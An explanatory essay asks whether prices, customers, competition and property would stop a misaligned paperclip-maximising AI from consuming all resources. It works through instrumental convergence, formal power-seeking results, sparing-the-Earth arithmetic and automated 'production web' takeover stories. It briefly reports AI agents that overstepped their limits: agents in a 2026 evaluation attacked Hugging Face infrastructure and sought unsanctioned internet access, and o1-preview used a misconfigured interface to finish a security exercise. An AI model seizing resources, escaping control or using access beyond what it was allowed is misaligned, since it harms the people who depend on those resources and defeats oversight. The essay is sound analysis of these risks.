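# Whether market forces would stop a misaligned AI from consuming all resources

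## The claim that an AI would consume everything, and the economic objection

According to a well-known argument about artificial intelligence (AI), a misaligned optimiser, meaning an AI that reliably pursues a goal humans do not share, would turn every available resource to that goal. The AI in the argument is usually also a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Economists and others have replied that some economic force would stop it before it had taken everything. They have proposed prices, customers, competition, property and the AI's own dependence on people. Here, "restraint" means any of these forces.

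The argument that an AI would consume everything starts from what a machine could do with more resources, while the economic objection starts from how anyone gets resources.

### The paperclip argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous with an example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses it to make the modest point that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he uses the example to describe an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine transforms first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and did not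 predict that this particular accident would happen.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave a general reason why an AI built to make paperclips would try to take the planet. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described several "drives", or tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. In a 2013 post, *Rational agents have universal drives*, he gives it a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and tutors, and its utility function doesn't penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and rivals can't take them first.

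In a March 2008 conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. His 2013 post lists ways to get resources from others, ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to murder. The economic objection is largely a claim about why an AI would trade rather than use the other methods. Omohundro did not think the drives were beyond control. He called for building systems with cooperative goals, and for laws and enforcement like those that keep human sociopaths in check.

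Bostrom later split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

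Neither thesis alone implies that the world would end. The full argument has six premises, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

1. A highly capable AI can have a goal in which human welfare has no place. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it is a claim about what is possible. It gives no probability.
2. Somebody builds such an AI, and its goal then stays put. Bostrom's reason for expecting it to stay put is that an agent which let its goal change would achieve less of its present goal.
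3. More resources help the AI at every scale. Instrumental convergence supports the idea that more is useful, but "at every scale" is an extra claim.
4. The useful resources include those that people live on. Bostrom notes that human beings are themselves physical resources, and possibly threats as well.
5. The AI can get hold of these resources at a cost worth paying.
6. No rival, law or other incentive stops it first.

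Philosophers have challenged the third premise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality biases such an agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires, but he concluded that we should not consider it more likely than not to seek resources. One reply is that instrumental convergence concerns actions that better position an agent to pursue its goal later, and that Gallow's models contain no such actions. The dispute matters less for a paperclip maker, because its goal is not randomly selected and steel plainly helps it achieve that goal.

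There is now some evidence from working systems too. In 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation in which some tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 AI agents set up an unsanctioned message board, and hundreds of them went on to attack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, said afterwards that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet access, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help. That looks like convergence on a useful means, but it is not evidence of unlimited demand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, is an example of formal work on that question.

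The original argument defends its fifth and sixth premises least. Joshua Gans, an economist, observed in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the story simply assumes the AI will develop a means of appropriating resources. Bostrom limits his thesis, saying that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for acquiring resources or that competes with agents of similar power. He also allows that somebody might make promoting human welfare the AI's best way to achieve its own goal.

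### The economic objection

The strongest form of the economic objection is that the ordinary market economy is already such a situation. A paperclip company might hand its purchasing and production to an AI. The AI would need steel, electricity and money. Its final goal would be to increase the number of paperclips in existence, and profit would be only a means to that goal.

Suppose the company sells 10 million boxes of paperclips a year at $1.00 each. Each box takes 50 cents of steel, 20 cents of electricity and 15 cents of everything else, so the company earns 15 cents a box, or $1.5 million a year. The AI then raises output to 40 million boxes. Offices won't buy four times as many paperclips at the old price, so the company has to cut the price to 60 cents to sell them all. The steel mill also charges more for the larger order, which raises the cost of steel to 55 cents a box. Each box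 now costs 90 cents to make and sells for 60, so the company loses 30 cents a box, or $12 million a year. If it has $6 million in cash and credit, it runs out of money in six months, and the steel mill and the power company stop supplying it.

The AI hit its budget constraint, which is the limit on spending set by what an agent owns, earns or can borrow. It was also subject to market feedback, the way prices, profits and losses lead buyers and sellers to change how much they use or make. The product's price fell as the AI made more of it, and the price of steel rose as the AI bought more.

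A richer AI could absorb such losses for longer, but the feedback would grow stronger as it tried to buy more. As its orders drive up the price of steel, builders switch to timber, car makers use thinner panels, scrap dealers collect more and mining companies open new pits. At first this frees steel for the AI. But each further tonne has to come from somebody who values it more than the last seller did, and eventually from people whose steel holds up a bridge or a hospital. They can refuse to sell, because property rights give owners the legal power to use a thing, keep others off it and sell it only on terms they accept. To buy everything, the AI must be able to pay for everything, and if it starts with little, it can earn that much only by making things that other people value more than what they give up in exchange.

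Even if nobody charged the AI for resources, it would have reason not to waste them, because using a resource one way has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. Steel made into paperclips today cannot go into a power station that would let the company make far more of them in ten years. A patient paperclip maker therefore has its own reason to invest and trade for a long time, although this only postpones the conversion of everything into paperclips.

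The adjustment stops at an equilibrium, where supply equals demand or no party can gain by changing only its own choice. According to the objection, the paperclip company would then have some of the steel and everyone else would have the rest.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to learning machines. Every agent declares how much it values the possible joint actions, a mechanism chooses one, and each agent makes a payment that depends on what the others declared. An agent can learn how much it will have to pay for the joint action it prefers, just as it learns the rest of its environment. But the payments constrain only an agent that has to act through the mechanism, and the market version of the objection has the same weakness.

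The objection is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI having any goodwill. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, repeats Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the baker's regard for his own interest, not to his benevolence. If self-interest under market rules can make a baker useful to strangers, it might do the same for a machine that is indifferent to them. People who make the objection can therefore accept that the AI is misaligned and always has a use for more resources. They argue only that getting everything would not be worth what the AI would have to give up, and that something would stop it first.

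### What the first welfare theorem promises

A famous result stands behind the economist's confidence in markets. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium wastes nothing. The exact meaning of "wastes nothing" is that no rearrangement of goods could make one party better off without making another worse off. The conditions are demanding:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to move prices.
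- Everything that anyone cares about has a market, so that no cost falls on outsiders.
- Buyers know what they are buying.
- Everybody respects property and contracts.
- Every party always has something it would like a little more of.

The proof is short. Suppose that, starting from an equilibrium, some rearrangement did make one party better off and nobody worse off. At market prices the improved party's new bundle of goods must cost more than that party had to spend, or it would have bought the bundle already. Every other party's new bundle must cost at least what that party had to spend, since otherwise it could have done better for itself with the change. Add these up, and the new arrangement costs more than the value of everything there is. But it uses only things that exist, so it cannot. (An economy with production needs one more step, which is that no firm could have earned a higher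 profit at those prices.)

An outcome can be efficient in the theorem's sense even if nobody survives. Suppose the paperclip AI owns all the land, steel and energy, and people have nothing to offer that it would buy. It turns everything into paperclips and the people starve. This outcome is efficient because feeding even one person would leave the AI with fewer paperclips and so make it worse off. A world in which people own nearly everything and the AI runs one modest factory can be efficient too. The two outcomes differ because of who owned what at the start, which the theorem takes as given. To prove that an equilibrium exists, economists often assume that each person could live on what they start with.

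The conditions may also fail. An AI that buys a large share of the world's steel moves the price. Costs may fall on outsiders, which is the main worry in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. A noisy bakery can negotiate with its neighbours, but controlling air pollution across a city requires a government, and controlling worldwide pollution requires treaties. The danger from AI is worldwide, delayed and disputed. The essayist, who has a Chicago doctorate and wrote a free-market textbook, concludes that competition is probably pushing firms to build the AI that market forces would then have to restrain. The most important condition here is strong property rights. A reader commenting on the essay notes that bargaining over such costs depends on these rights, and that an AI takeover could overpower the governments that enforce them. A high price for steel would not restrain an AI that could take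 it without paying.

### The questions to ask, in order

Economists have written little about what such an AI would choose to do. Thompson (2026) observes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that most of their work on AI catastrophe weighs economic growth against danger and takes the harm as given. A smaller literature, including *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Gans, Thompson and Pinter, 2026), examines the incentives the AI itself would face.

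Anyone who claims that market forces would or would not stop the AI has to answer six questions. Their order matters because each later question assumes that the restraints in the earlier ones were not enough to stop the AI.

1. Does demand stop? The paperclip AI may reach satiation, the point beyond which more steel is worth nothing to it. If it does so early enough, no outside restraint is necessary.
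2. Are customers needed? The company in the example failed because people would not buy 40 million boxes at a price that covered the cost. An AI with another source of money, or one that trades mainly with other machines, might not care what people buy.
3. Does competition remove wasteful systems? A rival whose AI pursues profit can undersell the paperclip company and take its business. This removes the company only if waste shows up as a higher cost, and if the rival's AI is any better.
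4. Can people live by work or by ownership? Markets can function perfectly and still leave wages below subsistence, the goods a person needs to stay alive. People would then depend on what they own.
5. Must the AI pay? Every restraint that works through prices presumes that it buys its steel and does not take it.
6. Does it need people? An AI strong enough to take the steel may still rely on human beings to mine the ore and keep the power stations running, and what they can withhold would then count for more than what they can charge.

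## Whether the AI's demand for resources has a limit

An office with no paperclips gets a lot of use out of its first box, but the tenth goes into a drawer and the hundredth is a nuisance. Each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, because people put the first units to their most urgent uses. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. It only partly explains why people stop buying. They also want other things, so a buyer stops when another dollar spent on paperclips would do less good than the same dollar spent on lunch, usually long before paperclips become worthless.

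The paperclip AI wants other things only as a means to more paperclips. Whether its demand stops depends on how its score rises with the number of paperclips. Under a linear goal, every paperclip adds the same amount to the score. Under a goal with diminishing returns, each further paperclip adds less than the one before, but always adds something. In the table below, the score for this goal is the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips, so it goes up by one point each time the number grows tenfold. Under a capped goal, paperclips beyond a fixed number, here one million, add nothing.

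| Paperclips made | Linear score | Score with diminishing returns | Score capped at one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 6 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 9 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 12 | 1 million |

Only an AI with a capped goal reaches a point where more paperclips add nothing to its score. An AI with diminishing returns that already has a trillion paperclips still gains a tiny amount by turning a bridge's steel into more, and it gains nothing by leaving the steel in place. When it is certain what will happen, it makes exactly the same choices as a linear maximiser, which values every paperclip equally, because both prefer any larger number of paperclips to any smaller one.

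A linear maximiser and an AI with diminishing returns behave differently when there is risk. Suppose each can safely make a billion paperclips, or try to seize the world's steel, which would give it 100 billion if it succeeded and one million if it failed. At even odds, the attempt yields about 50 billion paperclips on average, so the linear maximiser goes ahead. The AI with diminishing returns, which gains one point for each tenfold increase in paperclips, would get 11 points if it succeeded and 6 if it failed. That averages 8.5, so it keeps the 9 points it can have for certain. It would try only if its chance of success were above 60%. Diminishing returns might therefore protect people from an AI that could easily lose, but the protection weakens as the AI gets stronger.

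### Regions the AI does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what a maximiser does with a part of the world it doesn't care about. They split the universe into regions. At each step the maximiser divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it has put in a region determine which actions it can take there. Its total score is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and it follows whichever feasible plan has the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

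The key idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. The main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If a cheap lunch there would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without it, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because the region adds the same constant to every plan's score, and the plan with the cheap lunch scores higher elsewhere than any plan that takes nothing from the region. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares about the region a little still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

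In a toy version, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by permanently destroying a bit, and spends a unit to switch a 0 to a 1. Suppose humans live in a region of four bits, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in its own region, which starts as four 0s. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to destroy two of its own bits to switch the other two, and it scores 2. If it destroys all four human bits instead, it can switch all four of its own, and it scores 4.

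An agent that does value 1s in the human region also changes that region. It sets bits there to 1 and burns what it can't use, so that at most one 0 remains. People who wanted some other pattern lose it whether or not the agent values 1s there.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, but argues that the theorems give no reason to expect such indifference. The weight on each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large weight so that resources flow into it. That helps only if the AI values the right things there. In the Bit Universe, the AI would fill a heavily weighted region with 1s regardless of what its inhabitants want. But Thorstad is right that the theorems start from what the agent wants, so they cannot show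 how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

The model also makes strong assumptions about the agent's abilities. The agent always finds the best possible plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes it more or less omniscient. It acts without uncertainty about the results, and it stands outside the world it acts on, so the model handles its destruction only awkwardly. Other agents appear only as things whose behaviour it can predict. The model has no prices, so it can represent inhabitants who charge for their resources, or fight for them, only by increasing the resources the agent must use to obtain theirs. In these terms, the economic objection amounts to a claim that obtaining resources on Earth would use up a lot of the agent's own.

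### Goals with a cap

The main theorem's condition can fail if the AI's goal has a cap. If an AI wants one million paperclips and has already made them from its own steel, extra resources cannot improve the result, and the theorem no longer implies that it must take them. But its goal gives it no reason to leave them alone. Some of its optimal plans may strip the human region of resources and others may not, and it has no preference between them.

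Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a cap gives even less protection than this, because a sensible agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the goal gives one point if at least a million paperclips exist and nothing otherwise. The AI counts a million paperclips, with a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted, so its expected score is 0.999999. A second counting machine would cut the chance of error to one in a billion and raise the score to 0.999999999. The gain is tiny, but the AI gives up nothing it values to get it. It can then build better sensors and a guard against thieves. The cap limits how many paperclips the AI wants, but not its demand for certainty. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point by listing, alongside the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence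 that only wants to keep a single button pressed.

One reply is to build an AI that satisfices, meaning it accepts any plan that is good enough. An AI told to be 99% sure that it has made a million paperclips could stop after counting them once. Another reply is to include a penalty for effort in the AI's own goal. If the AI loses 0.00001 points for each tonne of steel it uses, then a second counting machine that can add at most 0.000001 points is not worth building if it needs more than a tenth of a tonne. This is the better reply because it gives the AI a reason to stop, while satisficing only allows it to. The penalty has to be part of the AI's goal, because a bill that only its owner pays need not change what the AI does.

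Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked, doubts that such limits would last. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that building a maximiser is itself a way to get a good-enough result. A lazy AI might find that building a hard-working one takes the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about satisficing. The argument shows that an AI with only a threshold could build a maximiser, not that it would. A penalty on effort would discourage this if it also covered everything the AI's successors and contractors used, but somebody would have to write that into the goal and keep it there.

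Yudkowsky thinks training is unlikely to produce a goal that limits an AI's demand for resources. He considers a goal about the whole world simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, the AI will always have a use for more energy if even one of them is unbounded. He also argues on commercial grounds that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another.

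His example of an AI that doesn't limit its effort comes from 2024, when OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a computer security exercise. The machine the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text it was looking for. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of unlimited demand, because the model was trying to finish a task that had an end.

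### The price of sparing the Earth

Some people accept that a superintelligence might want ever more energy and still expect it to leave the Earth alone, because there is so much energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The numbers look encouraging at first. The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts a share of the Sun's output equal to the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere of that radius around the Sun:

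π × (6.4 million m)² ÷ (4π × (150 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that much. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for the same share of his $170 billion fortune, which comes to $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it. He still doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, and his being rich is no reason to expect that he will. (Yudkowsky argues separately that people could not count on buying the sunlight through trade.)

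A linear maximiser values each additional paperclip as much as the first, so it would want the Earth's sunlight however much energy it already had. That sunlight carries about 170 million billion watts, enough for more than eight trillion paperclips a second if each takes 20 kilojoules to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that even if energy is easier to collect in space, the AI could collect it there and strip the Earth as well. Anyone who expects the AI to leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that anyone can, since an average square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. Early on, when the AI has few machines to send out, it might go to the asteroids first. That would change the order in which it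 takes resources, but perhaps not what is left at the end.

More hopeful people reply that the AI would give up so little sunlight by leaving the gap that it would not have to care about humans very much to do so. If it valued a living humanity as much as one billionth of the Sun's output, it would gain by leaving the gap, because it would lose less than half that amount. An AI could be badly misaligned and still care this much about people.

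The abundance of energy in the solar system helps people only if the AI has diminishing returns and cares about them at least slightly. A linear maximiser would have to value people more than the eight trillion paperclips a second it would forgo by leaving Earth its share of the energy, however much energy it had elsewhere. For an AI with diminishing returns, that loss is trivial. On the logarithmic scale in the table, giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion lowers the score by about two ten-billionths of a point, so almost any concern for people would outweigh it.

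That is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He says an AI that cared about humans would not need a large solar system to keep everyone alive, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total. But he doubts that an AI with a little concern for something would happen to care about humans. If Arnault gave $77 to one random purpose after another, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible purposes. This argument assumes that an AI's concerns are close to random, which is doubtful when people train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being useful to humans.

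By sparing the Earth, the AI would also lose more than sunlight. It would give up the planet's metals and leave people free to switch it off or build a rival. An AI that cared only slightly about people might also leave them very little. The 800 gigawatts in Yudkowsky's example is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI could keep everyone alive and still take nearly all of that sunlight.

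### From useful to all of it

Much of this argument assumes an agent that wants one thing. Thorstad's more recent criticism, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that this assumption hides two large steps. The first is from the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals to the claim that they would pursue it. The second is from that claim to the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

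Misalignment alone does not imply that an AI would try to consume all resources. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument needs a much stronger assumption, such as what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", where the AI values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A goal whose value grows linearly with resources can easily outweigh that harm if resources are plentiful, but one whose value is capped may never do so.

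Thorstad also doubts that training would produce such an extreme. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model knew the right answer, but it shows much less about what an AI would do when acting on its own if the forbidden method worked.

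Thorstad is equally sceptical of a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, the agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. They conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. It contains a huge number of connected, harmless states, in which the agent does things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions would favour going there. If a clever agent really would go, we could easily make it safe by giving it a Dreamland. But if it would recognise that all the sheep-counting is much alike and stay away, then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of options available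 to it.

Gallow's doubts about resource-seeking, described earlier, suggest something similar. Gallow found only one further bias, towards choices that leave an agent more choices later. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin challenges an earlier step in the argument by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion.

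The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a partial answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position expands the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Money, energy and computing power might expand the range in this way, though Tarsney says that this idealises them quite a bit.

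Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for these his method often gives no answer. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof relies on a kind of choice that can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leave each of the others at about 8%. Which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a perfect outcome is worth 1 and a terrible one 0. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible can expect 1 if it rules out the terrible one, but only 0.92 if it raises the chance of a good one. An agent that values just one outcome can expect 0.25 if it raises the chance of that outcome, but only 0.11 if it rules out another.

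The uncertainty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most maximisers, whatever their goals, would have reason to seek such power unless the attempt would badly set back their goals or they could already expect something very good without it. An AI that wants a million paperclips and owns a working factory may well already expect a very good outcome. A linear maximiser probably doesn't, because even a very large factory would produce only a tiny fraction of what the AI could make from the whole solar system.

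## Whether the AI needs paying customers

A linear maximiser always has a use for another tonne of steel, so only something outside its goal could stop it from acquiring more. Customers are an obvious candidate because their money pays for the steel.

*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that begins with Bostrom's paperclips, uses windscreen wipers to explain how buyers guide production. Soviet planners had to guess how many spare blades drivers would need. They guessed too low, and thieves often took the blades off parked cars. In a market economy, bad weather breaks more blades, drivers buy replacements, the price goes up and manufacturers make more. The paperclip company with 40 million boxes to sell met the same feedback, but with a surplus instead of a shortage.

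Market feedback strongly restrains a company that makes paperclips to earn money, but it has less effect on an AI that wants the paperclips themselves, because such an AI will give up profit to make more of them.

### How much each kind of maker produces

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the price of a clip is 10 minus the number of clips on sale, but never below zero, and each clip costs 2 to make. (One "clip" can stand for a truckload.) If the company makes and sells Q clips, for Q up to 10, its profit is (10 − Q) × Q − 2Q, or 8Q − Q².

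| Clips made and sold | Price of each | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | −200 |

A profit maximiser produces 4 clips and makes a profit of 16. It doesn't produce a fifth, because that would add 1 to revenue and 2 to cost. A clip maximiser that has to break even, and sells whatever it makes, produces 8. The market still limits it, because a ninth clip would lower the price to 1 and leave the company with a loss of 9.

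Now suppose the AI also has 20 of outside money. It can cover a loss of 20, so it makes 10 clips and the price falls to zero. The 20 bought only two extra clips because each one lowered the price of all the others. But the price can't fall below zero, so from here on only funding limits output, not demand for paperclips. Every further 2 buys one more clip, so 200 of outside money pays for 100 clips and 2 million pays for a million.

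This AI has been selling too many clips. Unsold clips count towards its goal as much as sold ones, so it has no reason to flood the market. It does best to sell 5 clips at a price of 5, which brings in 25, the most these buyers will ever pay in total. The AI can spend that on making 12.5 clips and keep the 7.5 it doesn't sell. With 20 of outside money, it makes 22.5 clips. It never sells the extra clips, so they don't lower the price, and every 2 of outside money pays for another clip, starting with the first 2.

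If all the customers stopped buying, the AI would lose 25 of revenue and therefore make 12.5 fewer clips. That is more than half the output of an AI with 20 of outside money, but only about one clip in 80,000 for an AI with 2 million.

The example leaves out the steel market, where the AI is a buyer. If the cost of every clip rose by 1 for each hundred the AI made, 20,000 of outside money would pay for about 1,300 clips, compared with 10,000 at a constant cost of 2. This is a real restraint, but it comes from other people's demand for steel and would work just as well if nobody had ever wanted a paperclip.

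An AI can do without customers for the product it most wants to make, such as paperclips, long before it can do without customers altogether. The money to make paperclips could come from the AI's owner, a bank loan, share trading, another business or theft. Most of these sources involve other people who can refuse. A bank wants to know how the company will repay a loan, and an AI that funds its paperclips by selling software depends on the people who buy the software.

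The AI might also change what customers want, and their willingness to pay doesn't restrain a company that can create it. If advertising raised the most that anyone would pay from 10 to 20, the AI that sells everything it makes would break even at 18 clips, up from 8. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* gives OxyContin as an example. Purdue Pharma played down the risk of addiction when it marketed the painkiller, doctors prescribed it, and people kept paying for it even as it ruined their lives.

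### Universal Paperclips

In Universal Paperclips, which the game designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The AI needs customers at first but later has none. The number at the top of the screen counts every clip made, including the unsold ones. *2017*, an essay in a series on the history of text games, reproduces an early screen. The player has made 37 clips, 29 of them still unsold, and has $2.00 in the bank. Clips sell for 25 cents each, and a new spool of wire costs $16, the price of 64 clips. If people stopped buying, the player would soon run out of wire.

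Marketing and stock-trading upgrades then weaken this dependence. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer bought an upgrade that influences consumers with "neuro-resonant frequencies" and saw public demand rise to 886%. According to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, stock trading pays for new machines far faster than selling paperclips does. Trading profits are the outside money in the example above.

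Finally, the AI releases its HypnoDrones, which put the world under its control, and it no longer has to sell anything. The later screens give prices in paperclips. Another factory costs 22 quadrillion clips, or about 17 seconds of output at the rate shown. The AI still has to economise, because a clip used for a drone can't go towards a factory, and its machines already use more than three-quarters of the power from its solar farms. But these are opportunity costs inside one organisation, and nobody outside it receives a payment or can refuse one.

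The game is an illustration, not a forecast, because Lantz wrote the rules. An economist could also fairly object that its AI gets rid of the customers by mind control. The harder question is whether machines could do without human customers while still paying for everything they use.

### Whether production would collapse

A common argument says they couldn't. Workers are also customers. If AI takes their jobs, they can't buy what it makes, and production stops.

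An AI seems to need paying customers because firms pay wages, households spend them, and the money returns to the firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' GDP, and that about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same reasoning. It says that if AI replaced most workers, policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income would be necessary, in part to "sustain aggregate demand for the goods produced by AI".

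This is correct for goods that only people want. A bakery whose customers have no income will close, however good its robots are. But the whole economy need not shrink, because other buyers can replace households. Suppose total spending is 100 a year, with households spending 70 and everyone else 30. Households then lose their wages and cut their spending to 20. If nothing else changed, half of all production would stop. But the steel and electricity once used to make things for households would still be available, at lower prices. A company could buy them to build data centres, or an AI could buy them to make paperclips. If such buyers raise non-household spending from 30 to 80, total spending returns to 100. National statistics would show a great deal of investment and no decline in GDP.

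The changeover might be rough, because firms that sell to households would cut their orders at once, while the new buyers would need time and money to expand. AI companies depend on investors who expect somebody to pay for AI eventually, so a bad enough slump could delay AI itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, says that such accounts explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. A collapse in consumer spending might interrupt that progress. A shortage of customers could therefore give people time, especially while AI companies are still small and in debt, but it is a much less reliable way to stop an AI that already has the money to replace those customers.

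### Firms that buy from one another

An article on automated companies from FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes Vitalik Buterin imagining a cloud computing service that starts as an automated business on one server. When its profits rise, it rents another server and installs its own software there. The service would need customers, but they wouldn't have to be human.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) takes this idea to its extreme in *Ascended Economy?*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars, so that a suburban mother can drive her child to football practice. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change increases profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so every company still has a paying customer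 even though the mother is no longer one of them.

The smallest such economy in Alexander's essay has two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses the robots to produce steel. He gives no numbers, but suppose the robot company makes ten robots from 100 tonnes of steel and trades them for 110 tonnes. The steel company uses the robots to mine 120 tonnes before they wear out, hands over the 110 it owes and keeps 10. Each company is now 10 tonnes better off, and they can repeat this on a larger scale. No human has bought anything. The trade was voluntary and profitable for both companies, so nothing in the market signals that something has gone wrong.

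Real companies need far more than steel and robots, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know whether a whole economy could work this way. In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how it might happen. In his story, software that manages companies spreads because firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities find that they can deal with each other faster than with anyone else. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that can run without any input from companies outside it. People are delighted for years, because the web also sells them many cheap goods. The low prices make it hard to bring an antitrust case, because such cases are judged by whether consumers are worse off. Eventually the companies use up or destroy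 farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In a third, human banks and regulators work hard to keep up, and countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. He concludes that making one company's AI safe wouldn't be enough, because competitive pressure would lead another company to take its place.

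In the fastest version, an automated property company builds free solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day within a year. Other automated firms subsidise it because the houses make the public like those firms. The companies now want people's goodwill rather than their money. This leaves people in a weaker position than customers, because the gifts can stop once the companies no longer need that goodwill.

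Critch's story depends on giving the companies the rough aim of "maximizing production", which keeps the factories running when people have all they want. A company that really maximised profit for human shareholders would have no reason to keep making things nobody would pay for. The ending also depends on force as well as trade, because the companies' facilities are "well-defended" by the time people try to stop them. Trade explains how people could lose their importance as customers, but it doesn't by itself explain why they couldn't shut the factories down.

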